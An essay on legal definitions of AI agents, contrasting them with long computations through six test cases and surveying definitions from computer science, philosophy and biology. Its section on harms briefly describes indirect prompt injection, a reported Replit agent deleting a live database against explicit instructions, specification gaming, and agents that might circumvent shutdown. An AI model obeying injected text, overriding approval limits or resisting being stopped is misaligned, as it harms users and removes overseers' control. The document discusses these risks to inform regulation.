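# What separates an autonomous AI agent from a long computation: criteria for definitions in law and policy

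## Why the line matters, and six cases to test it on

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers, book travel and sort email. A long computation, such as a weather simulation, is a program that runs for hours or days but affects the world only through the result it returns to whoever started it. The two can look alike from outside because each starts from a single instruction and then runs unattended for a long time. Lawmakers who want to regulate agents but not long computations need a criterion that separates them.

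No agreed criterion exists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the policy questions that agents raise and had to proceed without a consensus definition. The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), its drafters defined "AI system" to apply regardless of architecture, so the Act covers agents along with many systems that are not agents. Osmond and Jego's *Mind The Gap* (2026) surveyed eleven legal and policy texts and found no widely adopted, binding definition in any major treaty or statute.

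### What depends on the definition

Legal duties attach to definitions. In its analysis of *SB 1106*, a bill to define "agentic artificial intelligence", California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) pointed out that a company's compliance obligations and liability can depend on whether its product falls under a statutory term.

Registration is the clearest example. The draft *AI AGENT Act* (2026) from Senator Warner's office would have the US Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents and would require agents to act loyally towards their users. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The same document recommends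 tests designed for agents and a phased rollout before wide deployment.

Other duties attach to broader terms than "agent", and similar duties could come to attach to a definition of agents. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California's SB 947, which concerns "automated decision systems" at work, among the laws the governor signed on 30 September. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026), an employer who relies mainly on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the output and must then notify the worker. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill on AI systems in general, contains separate provisions on the liability of developers and of deployers, the businesses that put a system to use.

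A definition can be overinclusive, covering harmless systems, or underinclusive, leaving out dangerous ones. New York City ran into the first problem in 2017, when its council set up a task force on automated decision systems. A city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the task force had planned to examine how the city used such systems, but by the end of its eighteen months it had narrowed its goal to defining which ones needed oversight.

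SB 1106 had the opposite problem. An early version covered only systems with all three of its listed capabilities, one of which was the ability to reach beyond the system's own network. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that a system could carry out tasks on its own and use outside services, yet fall outside the definition because it lacked that one capability. The bill's author supplied a new definition. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a bill-tracking page, the bill then stalled in another committee on 13 August.

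An overinclusive definition wastes companies' and regulators' effort and may discredit the rule. An underinclusive one leaves harm unaddressed, and developers who want to avoid the rule can learn from it which design to choose. Osmond and Jego think existing definitions make both errors at once. In their view, definitions that reserve the term for the most elaborate systems create a safe harbour for an agent that uses a single model and does not persist, although such an agent can already take many steps with real tools.

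Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that policy makers should stop trying to define AI and should instead define the main sources of the risks they want to reduce, such as a particular application or the ability to act physically on the environment. The California committee, however, wanted umbrella terms to be simple and broad, because a legislature can narrow a broad term later more easily than it can widen a narrow one. These positions are compatible up to a point, since even a broad term needs a boundary and the risks are the obvious basis for setting it.

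### How an agent works

Most current agents contain a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The model receives a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. On its own, a model stops after returning that output.

To make an agent, developers surround the model with ordinary software, often called scaffolding. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. The central part is a tool loop. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt that contains the goal and a list of available tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. The model's output either names a tool to use or gives a final answer. If it names a tool, the scaffolding runs it, adds the result to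 the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit.

Osmond and Jego conclude from this arrangement that the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text, while an older and smaller one has a good deal of it once it runs in a loop with write access to a database. They seem right about where the power to act comes from. Their account is less useful as a guide to risk, because a weak model in a loop will fail at many tasks that a strong model can do, including harmful ones.

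Three further settings matter, and all of them lie outside the model:

- Permissions fix what the agent can reach, for example whether it may read files but not delete them. Security engineers recommend "least privilege", meaning only the access that the current task requires.
- Memory between runs is usually a store of notes. The scaffolding saves them and puts them into a later prompt, because the model itself retains nothing from one call to the next.
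- Human approval is a pause in the loop. The scaffolding holds back certain actions, such as payments, until a person confirms them.

The same model with the same prompt can therefore be harmless in one installation and dangerous in another.

### The harms a definition should catch

An agent's mistake may change something before anyone reviews it, whereas a chatbot's mistake reaches a reader who can ignore it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that agents pose heightened risks because people find it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm. The California committee cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The account comes from the customer, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin.

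Outsiders can also hijack an agent. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads while working, and the model treats them as part of its own instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and NIST counts it among the risks that ordinary software does not share. The damage depends largely on the agent's permissions. Casper and colleagues cite a warning from Huawei Cloud that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs directly on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so whoever compromises the agent controls the machine.

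Errors can also compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real agents fix some of their errors, so this figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, but errors do compound in practice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes small instabilities that grow into large departures from the intended behaviour, and mentions that Microsoft responded to one such failure by limiting the length of conversations.

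An agent may also pursue a goal against its owner's wishes with no attacker involved. NIST gives the example of specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal wording of an objective but defeats its purpose. The Replit incident is another example, since by Lemkin's account the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. A more serious case would be an agent that circumvents attempts to stop it, which is why Casper and colleagues want override mechanisms that do not depend on the agent.

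The last harm is a gap in accountability, where something goes wrong and nobody can establish which agent did it, on whose behalf and with what authority. An agent can keep running after the session in which a user authorised it has ended, and some systems create and destroy agents within a single task. Responsibility may be unclear even when the facts are known. Osmond and Jego describe a business that takes a freely available model from one company, adds a tool loop and connects it to a live database. The AI Act assigns duties to "providers" and "deployers", but in Osmond and Jego's reading it does not make clear who is responsible for what the combined system does.

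### Four candidate criteria

Proposals for separating agents from other programs draw mainly on four criteria, alone or in combination:

- *Persistence*: continuing to run, or keeping state (stored information) between runs, over an extended period.
- *Environmental interaction*: acting on something outside the program and receiving inputs that those actions have changed.
- *Goal maintenance*: continuing to pursue the same objective when circumstances, obstacles or instructions change.
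- *Self-initiated action*: action that no person or outside program requested at that moment.

Many texts also mention autonomy, which here means how far a system operates without human involvement. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* reviewed existing definitions and found that they usually describe agents as having goals, a degree of autonomy, and the ability to perceive and act. Sustained operation over time was more common in descriptions of "agentic AI", a term that often refers to several agents working together.

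### The six cases

The cases below are deliberately ordinary. Each combines the four criteria differently, and a good definition should give a sensible result for all of them.

1. **The payroll program.** Once a month it reads hours and pay rates, calculates wages and sends payment instructions to a bank. Programmers fixed every rule in advance. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser used a payroll program in the 1990s as their example of software that is not an agent.
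2. **The thermostat.** It measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. It does this for years, and its owner supplies nothing but the target temperature.
3. **The proof search.** A program on a machine with no network connection looks for a proof of a mathematical statement. It may use a language model to suggest steps. After a week it returns one answer, and until then nothing outside the machine has changed.
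4. **The coding agent.** An engineer assigns it a task, such as moving a company's records to a new database system, and leaves. For ten hours it runs commands, reads the error messages and changes files, with access to the network throughout.
5. **The scheduled assistant.** It wakes every hour, reads the notes it saved earlier, checks its owner's mail and calendar, and picks its own next task. A few minutes later it stops until the next waking.
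6. **The transfer agent.** A user asks it to pay an invoice. It reads the invoice, finds the account number and sends the money, all within ten seconds of the request, and it keeps no memory afterwards.

Running time is the most tempting way to sort these cases because it is easy to measure, but it can mean either the length of a single uninterrupted run or the whole period a system is in service.

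| Case | One run | In service | Changes outside before a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Minutes | Years | Wages paid |
| Thermostat | Years | Years | Room warmer or cooler |
| Proof search | A week | A week | None |
| Coding agent | Ten hours | Ten hours | Files and services within its permissions |
| Scheduled assistant | Minutes | Months | Mail, calendar and whatever else it can reach |
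| Transfer agent | Ten seconds | Ten seconds | Money sent |

Suppose a rule covers any program that runs for more than an hour without a break. It would cover the thermostat, the proof search and the coding agent, but miss the scheduled assistant and the transfer agent. If the rule instead counted time in service, with a cutoff of one day, it would cover the assistant but also the payroll program, and it would no longer cover the coding agent. A cutoff low enough to include the transfer agent would cover all six.

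Restricting the rule to AI would exclude the payroll program and the thermostat, if the definition of AI is sound. It would still cover a proof search that uses a language model, even though the proof search has the least opportunity to cause the harms described above, because it holds no credentials and a person can check its answer before acting on it. The transfer agent can send money to the wrong account before its user checks the details, and an attacker who tampers with the invoice can choose the account.

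Running time is somewhat informative. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the International AI Safety Report, has contrasted chatbots with agents that "work on a problem for you for hours, days" and linked the difference to reduced oversight. In a ten-hour run, the coding agent can take many steps that nobody watches. But the proof search runs unwatched for nearly seventeen times as long without doing anything outside the machine that someone would need to undo.

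## Software definitions of the 1990s: feedback and running over time

Computer scientists faced this problem long before lawmakers did. In the mid-1990s, "agent" became a popular label for software that sorted email or searched the World Wide Web, and researchers disagreed about what, if anything, set such software apart from other programs. Two of their ideas, running over time and feedback, bear directly on long computations. Feedback is the part of a system's interaction with its environment in which the system's actions change its later inputs.

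The best-known definition comes from the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through ..." and as acting on that environment through effectors, such as a person's hands or a robot's motors. They count even a calculator's square-root function as "a very simple agent", because it perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. They call a clock a degenerate agent because it acts without perceiving anything.

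Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that this definition can cover all software. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and taking input counts as sensing and giving output as acting, then every program is an agent. The payroll program senses hours and pay rates, and the proof search acts by printing a proof.

Russell and Norvig offered the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and denied that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* concedes that viewing a calculator as an agent hardly helps us understand it. But a statute has to distinguish agents from other systems, so a definition that depends on how someone chooses to view a system is of little use in law.

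### Persistence and the weak notion of agency

Smith, Cypher and Spohrer (1994), in *Programming Agents without a Programming Language*, defined an agent as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". They worked at Apple on KidSim, a kit that let children build simulations. Each character in a simulation, such as a monkey that jumps over rocks, was an agent. Persistence distinguishes an agent from a subroutine, which runs when another part of a program calls it and then hands back control. The specific purpose distinguishes an agent from a large application with many functions. Neither condition distinguishes an agent from a long computation, since a weather simulation can run for days and has one purpose.

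*Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) lists "temporal continuity" among the qualities that researchers had proposed for agents. An agent with this quality runs continuously, whereas a "one-shot" computation turns a single input into a single output and then terminates. This contrast combines how long a program runs with how it handles inputs and outputs. A week-long proof search runs continuously, but it is also one-shot because it turns one statement into one answer. Etzioni and Weld's own agent, the Internet Softbot, planned and carried out sequences of network commands to meet a user's request, and it rarely lasted more than a few days before needing a reboot. If a long computation can outlast an agent, inputs and outputs are the more useful way to tell them apart.

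Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, proposed four properties, none of which mentions duration:

- *Autonomy*: the system operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- *Social ability*: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- *Reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
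- *Pro-activeness*: it also takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

They called this the weak notion of agency, and contrasted it with a stronger one that also describes agents in terms of mental states such as beliefs and intentions. Russell and Norvig used "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, which requires a system's behaviour to depend on its own experience and not just on what its designer built in.

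Autonomy in the weaker sense excludes very little. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* (1994), Wooldridge and Jennings pointed out that even a transistor could pass for an autonomous rational agent. Requiring social ability also excludes little, and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a primitive communication language would qualify.

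Requiring both reactivity and pro-activeness is more selective, for a reason Wooldridge explains in his later chapter *Intelligent Agents*. Having a goal does little to distinguish an agent, because every procedure has one, namely the result its author intended. But an ordinary procedure cannot cope if the world changes while it runs. It takes an input, computes an output, and relies on its starting assumptions staying true and its goal staying worthwhile. Wooldridge calls such programs functional systems and gives compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run, as the classic example.

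The proof search fits this description even though it runs for a week, because the axioms do not change in that time. But the coding agent's environment can change while it runs. Colleagues may edit the records it is moving, or a server may go down in the fourth hour.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Franklin and Graesser wanted one definition that would cover the broadest class of agents and still leave ordinary programs out. They admitted in advance that it "must fail around the edges". Starting from humans, most other animals, some mobile robots, software agents and the creatures in artificial-life simulations, they looked for what all of these share. The result, a definition of an "autonomous agent", has five parts:

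- *The agent is situated in an environment and is part of it.* The environment may be physical, but it may also be an operating system, a database, a network or a simulated world. For a thermostat it is a single variable, the temperature.
- *It senses that environment and acts on it.* One of their examples is Sumpy, a program that inhabits a file system. It senses by running commands that list files, and it acts by compressing some files and backing up others.
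- *It does so over time.* A software agent, once started, typically keeps going until it stops itself.
- *It pursues its own agenda.* For animals this means evolved drives. For software it means goals "designed in by some other agent".
- *It acts so as to affect what it senses later.* This is the feedback condition.

In the discussion before the definition, they add that nobody else should have to feed the agent its input or interpret and use its output. That requirement is stricter than anything in the definition itself, and it would count against any program that only produces an answer for a person to read.

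The payroll program fails two conditions for being an agent. It can be said to sense the world through its input and act on it through its output, but the output does not normally change what it senses later. It also fails the condition of running over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". Franklin and Graesser thought that one or both of these conditions exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly "environment" is defined.

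Their spell checker examples show that a program's task does not determine whether it is an agent. A checker that a user runs on a finished document reads the text, reports the errors and stops, so it fails to qualify for the same reasons as the payroll program. A checker that corrects words as the user types "might well be an agent", because it keeps running and each correction changes the text it monitors.

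According to Franklin and Graesser, a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. In their example, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a room without light. A regulator therefore cannot determine whether software is an agent by inspecting the software alone.

### Where the definition strains

The thermostat meets all five conditions. Franklin and Graesser accept this, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They concede that the class is probably too large to be useful as it stands, and they narrow it by adding properties such as learning or mobility for particular purposes.

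*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) excludes thermostats from its definition of an agent by requiring flexible action, meaning that a system is responsive, pro-active and social. Wooldridge's chapter, however, counts the thermostat as an agent, though not an intelligent one. Wooldridge drew the line in both places, which suggests that little depended on it at the time. A legal definition would have to choose one, and because flexibility is a matter of degree, companies and regulators could argue at length over whether a system is flexible enough to qualify.

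Franklin and Graesser objected to an IBM definition that required only "some degree of independence or autonomy" by asking about a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month". The example is just as awkward for their own definition, because an engineer can arrange the monthly run in two ways. The program can stay loaded all month and keep checking the date, or the operating system can start it on the 28th and close it afterwards. Employees get the same wages on the same day either way, but only the first version runs continuously.

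The first version passes the test of running over time if waiting counts as running. If waiting does not count, the scheduled assistant fails the test, because it is also idle for most of every hour. Its saved notes do not change this result, since a payroll program can also keep records between runs.

Russell and Norvig imagine a similar case, in which a clockmaker knows when a clock's owner will travel from California to Australia and builds in a mechanism to move the hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock would behave correctly, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. The same reasoning applies to a payday written into a program's code. The program acts without a request at that moment, but someone made the decision in advance.

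The feedback condition also has a weak point, which the word "normally" obscures. Suppose the payroll program adds each payment to a running total for the year and uses that total to calculate the next month's tax deduction. Its output now changes its later input. One could count the total as part of the program's memory rather than its environment, but then whether the program meets the condition depends on where an engineer happened to store a file.

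A better reply is that the total gives the program no new information, because it contains only what the program wrote there. The thermostat's feedback does include information from outside, because its next reading depends on both the heating and whether somebody has left a door open. The thermostat's next action depends on the combined effect.

Even so, some payroll programs would pass the feedback test. If the bank rejects a payment and the program corrects the account details and sends it again, the bank's response to its first action has determined its next one. Such a program would be an agent in roughly the way a thermostat is, with every rule fixed in advance. Feedback can separate programs that interact with the world from those that do not, but a law aimed at AI needs a further condition to exclude simple programs.

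### What "its own agenda" adds

The agenda clause does not seem to supply that further condition, because Franklin and Graesser allow designers to provide the agenda. In *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) writes that every autonomous agent needs built-in or evolved sources of motivation, which he calls drives. He says the thermostat has a drive to keep the temperature within a range, hardwired into its mechanism.

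Franklin also holds that the user acts when a program produces payroll checks, just as the carpenter acts when a hammer hits a nail. But one of his examples of an agent is Virtual Mattie, a clerical program with a drive to get seminar announcements out on time. A payroll program could seemingly have a drive to get wages out on time, so any difference between the two would have to come from the other clauses of the definition.

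*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an agent as any object that serves a goal, which may be someone else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds a person's coffee. An autonomous agent generates goals from its own motivations. The paper's example is a factory robot that normally fits tyres to cars but switches to the goal of recharging when its power runs low. The robot's designers presumably supplied its motivations, but nobody assigned it the goal of recharging at that moment.

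On this reading, the scheduled assistant comes closest to having an agenda because it picks its own next task. The coding agent and the transfer agent work on assigned tasks, so they have some of what *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* calls executive autonomy, roughly a free choice of means, but little motivational autonomy, which concerns the choice of goals. A law that required self-generated goals would leave out these two systems, which can delete records or send money to a stranger. If designed-in goals are enough, the clause excludes almost no systems.

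### The proof search and the choice of environment

The remaining criteria are running over time and feedback. The table applies each one separately to the six cases. Here, "environment" means only what lies outside the machine.

| Case | Runs over time | Actions change its later input |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Only if waiting counts | Not in the simple version |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes |
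| Proof search | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled assistant | Only if waiting counts | Yes, for example through replies to its mail |
| Transfer agent | For ten seconds | Only if it acts on the bank's response |

The transfer agent is a borderline case on both duration and feedback. Franklin and Graesser set no minimum duration, so ten seconds might be enough. But there is little feedback, because the harmful action, the payment, comes last. If the program then stops, the payment can't affect anything it reads. A strict feedback test would exclude this version but include one that checks whether the payment was rejected and tries again, even though both can pay the wrong person.

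Only one of the two reasons for excluding the payroll program applies to the proof search. The search runs without interruption for a week, so the test of running over time counts in favour of its being an agent. Its goal is as much its own as the thermostat's is. Only the feedback condition can exclude it, because nothing it does before it finishes changes the input it receives from outside.

Jennings and colleagues draw a similar line when they discuss MYCIN, an early expert system. MYCIN received its information through a user and gave advice to people, so it did not interact directly with any environment. Jennings and colleagues report that the roboticist Rodney Brooks put theorem provers in the same "disembodied" category.

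However, this exclusion depends on what is chosen as the environment. Inside the machine, the proof search may propose a step, receive an error from a proof checker and try a different step in response. If the checker is the environment, the search senses it, acts on it and affects what it senses next. Franklin and Graesser can hardly object that a checker is not a real environment, since they accept artificial-life agents whose whole world is in a computer's memory. Russell and Norvig also deny that the distinction between real and artificial environments is what matters.

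A legal definition based on feedback therefore has to specify which environment it means, for instance everything outside the machine running the program. This choice would also exclude a coding agent on a disconnected test machine, which seems right as long as the machine stays disconnected and nobody copies the agent's files to a connected one.

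## Minimal agency in biology and philosophy

The software definitions do not specify what makes a goal a system's own. Philosophers of action and theorists of simple organisms have both worked on that question, and their criteria differ greatly in strictness.

On the standard philosophical account, behaviour is an action if the agent's intentions cause it, and those intentions rest on what the agent believes and wants. Reaching for a bicycle is therefore an action, but being pushed towards it by the wind is not. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that Donald Davidson, the account's best-known defender, thought that having beliefs requires the concepts of truth and falsity, and that only users of language have those concepts. On this view, only human beings are agents.

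Other philosophers have a less demanding standard for belief. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) observe in *Transforming Agency* that anyone who equates thinking with drawing inferences from representations of the world can readily count language models as agents. Someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has drawn such an inference, and a language model can draw it too. A statute that relied on intentions would therefore leave courts with an unresolved dispute in the philosophy of mind. Settling the dispute would not help much, because a week-long proof search that uses a language model also draws inferences, so there would be as much reason to attribute beliefs to it as to the coding agent.

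Davidson's standard also excludes nearly all animals. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) see this as a reason to reject intention-based definitions, since it can plainly be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table. Researchers who study simple organisms and robots had a further reason to reject such definitions, because they wanted to explain complex minds by starting from simple behaviour and so needed a concept of agency that does not presuppose a mind.

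### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde make the most developed proposal of this kind in *Defining Agency* (2009). They belong to the enactivist school, which studies cognition as the activity of a body in its environment and rejects the view that cognition is computation over internal representations. They criticize earlier definitions, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, for relying on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. Anyone using such a definition to classify a payroll program must first decide whether reading a file counts as sensing.

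Their starting point was what the earlier definitions have in common: a system does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They drew three conditions from this description and held that a system must meet all of them:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its activity.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates that activity by norms of its own.

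The argument for individuality starts from the fact that observers can group things as they like. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds the grouping useful. The parts of a clock hold together physically, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on people who want to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually count as agents only in these observer-dependent senses. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. The regress stops only at something that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, as an organism does by constantly rebuilding itself.

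This argument seems to prove less than they need, because it shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries. Those agents could then draw boundaries for other things, as engineers do when they decide that a coding agent consists of a model, its scaffolding and its credentials. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) also separate two problems that the regress argument combines: how a system gets its boundary and how it starts an act.

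Asymmetry is harder to define, because a system and its environment always affect each other. Defining the agent as whichever side supplies the energy distinguishes a bacterium that swims using its own energy from one that drifts, but it excludes a gliding bird, which takes most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. Gliding to a target is surely something the bird does.

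Another option is to look for the side whose changes come first and statistically predict changes in the other. A person diving off a cliff is a counterexample. After the first split second, gravity and air resistance dominate the dive as they would an accidental fall, and statistical measures would struggle to tell the two apart without a large sample of nearly identical cases.

Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker notion, which they call modulation. An agent can change some of the conditions under which it and its environment interact. They express this in three equations:

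- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. Q stands for all the conditions that constrain their interaction, and p for those that the agent can change. The equations for S and E have the same form, and only the equation for p distinguishes the agent from the environment, because the change in p depends on the agent's state. This equation applies only during an interval T, since an agent need not be in control all the time. When the diver pushes off, p changes from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

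They admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as a variable within it. For example, a modeller can treat a thermostat's switch as a condition that determines how the room's temperature develops, in which case the thermostat modulates the interaction. The modeller can equally treat the switch as a variable in a loop that runs through the device and the room, and then there is no asymmetry.

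The normativity condition excludes activity that comes from within an individual but is not action. A person with Parkinson's disease is a distinct individual and the source of the tremor, but the tremor serves none of that person's goals. Actions can succeed or fail, unlike the motion of a planet, which cannot violate the law of gravity.

The system must also have its own standard of success. A thermostat that lets the room fall to 12°C fails by its owner's standard but is not harmed, whereas a bacterium that finds no food dies. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed. Franklin and Graesser, by contrast, accepted that designers could supply a program's agenda.

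The table gives their verdicts on five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

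### The definition and the bacterium

A list of conditions does not explain what kind of thing could meet them. The final definition therefore describes an organisation that would produce all three. A system S is an agent, for a particular interaction with an environment, if and only if it meets two requirements:

1. *S is an open autonomous system.* It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps to sustain at least one other, and in which any process would run down if isolated. The network also needs certain conditions that depend on the environment.
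2. *S modulates the interaction adaptively.* It changes the constraints on the interaction, and the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

The network determines the system's boundary, since whatever belongs to the network of mutual dependence is part of the system. It also determines the system's norms, because some changes keep the network going and others destroy it. "Autonomous" here means self-sustaining, which is a much stronger requirement than operating without human involvement.

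A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient meets both requirements. Its metabolism makes the molecules that carry it out and the membrane that holds them together. This organisation makes sugar good for the bacterium and certain other chemicals bad. As the bacterium swims, it senses whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling and adjusts how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation. On average this carries it towards more sugar, and absorbing the sugar keeps its metabolism running.

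The bacterium has no map and no notion of where it is. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, its environment amounts to changes in the intensity of one variable, which makes it no richer than a thermostat's. Unlike the thermostat, however, the bacterium depends on that variable for its existence.

Under this definition, an organism can be an agent in one interaction and not in another. A cell acts when it swims towards food, but not when water seeps through its membrane. The definition also does not strictly require life. The processes in the network could be habits or patterns of brain activity, and artificial systems that sustain themselves in a comparable way could also qualify.

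*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes how such an organisation could arise from ordinary chemistry. A rock persists without doing anything, but a tornado persists only while energy flows through it, and its overall pattern helps hold the moving air together. The tornado is identifiable and can destroy buildings, but it lacks full agency because it can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes.

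A protocell, a simple precursor of the living cell, goes further. In Barandiaran's example it runs on three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a molecule that assembles into a membrane. The loop regenerates its own ingredients and builds the membrane that contains it. B must produce M fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay, so there is a chemical sense in which a part can function well or badly. If the membrane also regulates how much food enters, the protocell begins to act.

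Barandiaran does not take machines as a starting point, because people design them and keep them in existence.

### Language models and tool loops

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions to large language models. They concluded that the models fail individuality and normativity, and partly fail asymmetry.

On individuality, they argue that people build and maintain a language model, which does nothing to produce itself. It is even unclear what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the set of mathematical operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the processing is about.

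On normativity, they point out that developers choose the function that training optimises, and that nothing in the model is at risk if it performs badly. They add as evidence that a model can often identify errors in its earlier output when asked, but does not do so unprompted. This evidence is weaker for agents, because a tool loop returns error messages to the model with nobody present. The argument about where the norm comes from still holds, since the engineer chose the task and the model loses nothing if the company's records are scrambled.

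A tool loop makes the most difference to asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model on its own, which retains nothing between calls, to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They list five additions engineers make to turn models into agents: external memory, planning, evaluation of the model's own output, tools, and interaction with other agents. Because each output can shape the next input, the source of the interaction shifts towards the model, which can partly change the course its prompt would otherwise set.

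The coding agent can install a program, open a connection to another server or leave a file that it will read three hours later. Each step changes the conditions of its later interactions, which is close to what the equation for p describes. But Barandiaran and Almendros deny that such systems are genuine agents, because the systems still lack individuality and norms of their own. They prefer to call language models automata, which carry out operations that people have defined.

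They accept that a language model with the right extensions may already count as an "autonomous agent" if the term only means an automatic system that efficiently completes a series of tasks. A legislature could adopt that meaning without contradicting them.

### Later and looser accounts

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. In their model, three things influence what an agent does: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of things it can do, and its surroundings. Its actions then change all three. An agent also develops new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may begin trying to crack open other objects.

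Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but fall short of agency, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on individual experience. Enactivists, however, treat single-celled organisms as the clearest example of an agent. A legislature that wanted to borrow "the scientific definition" of agency would have to choose between the two theories.

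Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but they thought some characters with stored memories qualified as agents within their simulated town. Of the six cases, the scheduled assistant again comes closest to their threshold, while the transfer agent, which has no memory, is far from it.

Tomczyk argues that a person and a device can form an agent together if each continually influences the other. The pair then meets all three conditions, but only because the living partner supplies the motive and the norms. Responsibility also stays with the person. An engineer who keeps correcting the coding agent as it works might form such a pair with it, but not if they leave it alone for ten hours, because the mutual influence stops. The account therefore gives little help with long unattended runs, where responsibility is most in doubt.

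Tomczyk makes a similar case for groups of people, whose members create shared norms by talking to each other. The systems theorist John Mingers has objected that a group does not produce its own members the way a cell produces its own molecules. If Tomczyk is right, a company that runs a coding agent could be an agent even though its software is not.

Ohmura and colleagues try to give self-determination a mathematical form. They start from supervenience, a relation in which a higher-level property cannot change unless something at a lower level does. The average speed of the molecules in a gas, for example, cannot change unless some molecule's speed does. If everything at the higher level is simply a function of the lower level, one can substitute that function into the equations and the higher level drops out. It explains nothing extra. To avoid this, they add a list of target equations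 that changes by a law of its own. Leaving out some auxiliary variables and renaming the functions, the model is:

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), e(t))
- c(T+1) = g(c(T))

Here x is the physical state, c is the list of targets, and e is the error, meaning how far the system is from satisfying the targets. A target might require that two functions inside the system give the same result when applied in either order. T counts the steps at which the targets can change. The lower level adjusts x until the error disappears and the system settles. When g replaces the target, an error appears again and the system starts to move. Ohmura and colleagues identify g with the "I" that initiates an act.

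They claim that their model satisfies individuality and asymmetry and can satisfy normativity, but they concede that it is not yet clear how a system would come to have meaningful goals. This is a large concession, because normativity is about where goals come from. A sceptic could add that the list of targets must be stored somewhere in the hardware, in which case the model would describe two sets of physical variables and the higher level would have no special standing. They also define individuality as having an initiator inside the system, whereas the original idea was a system that produces its own boundary.

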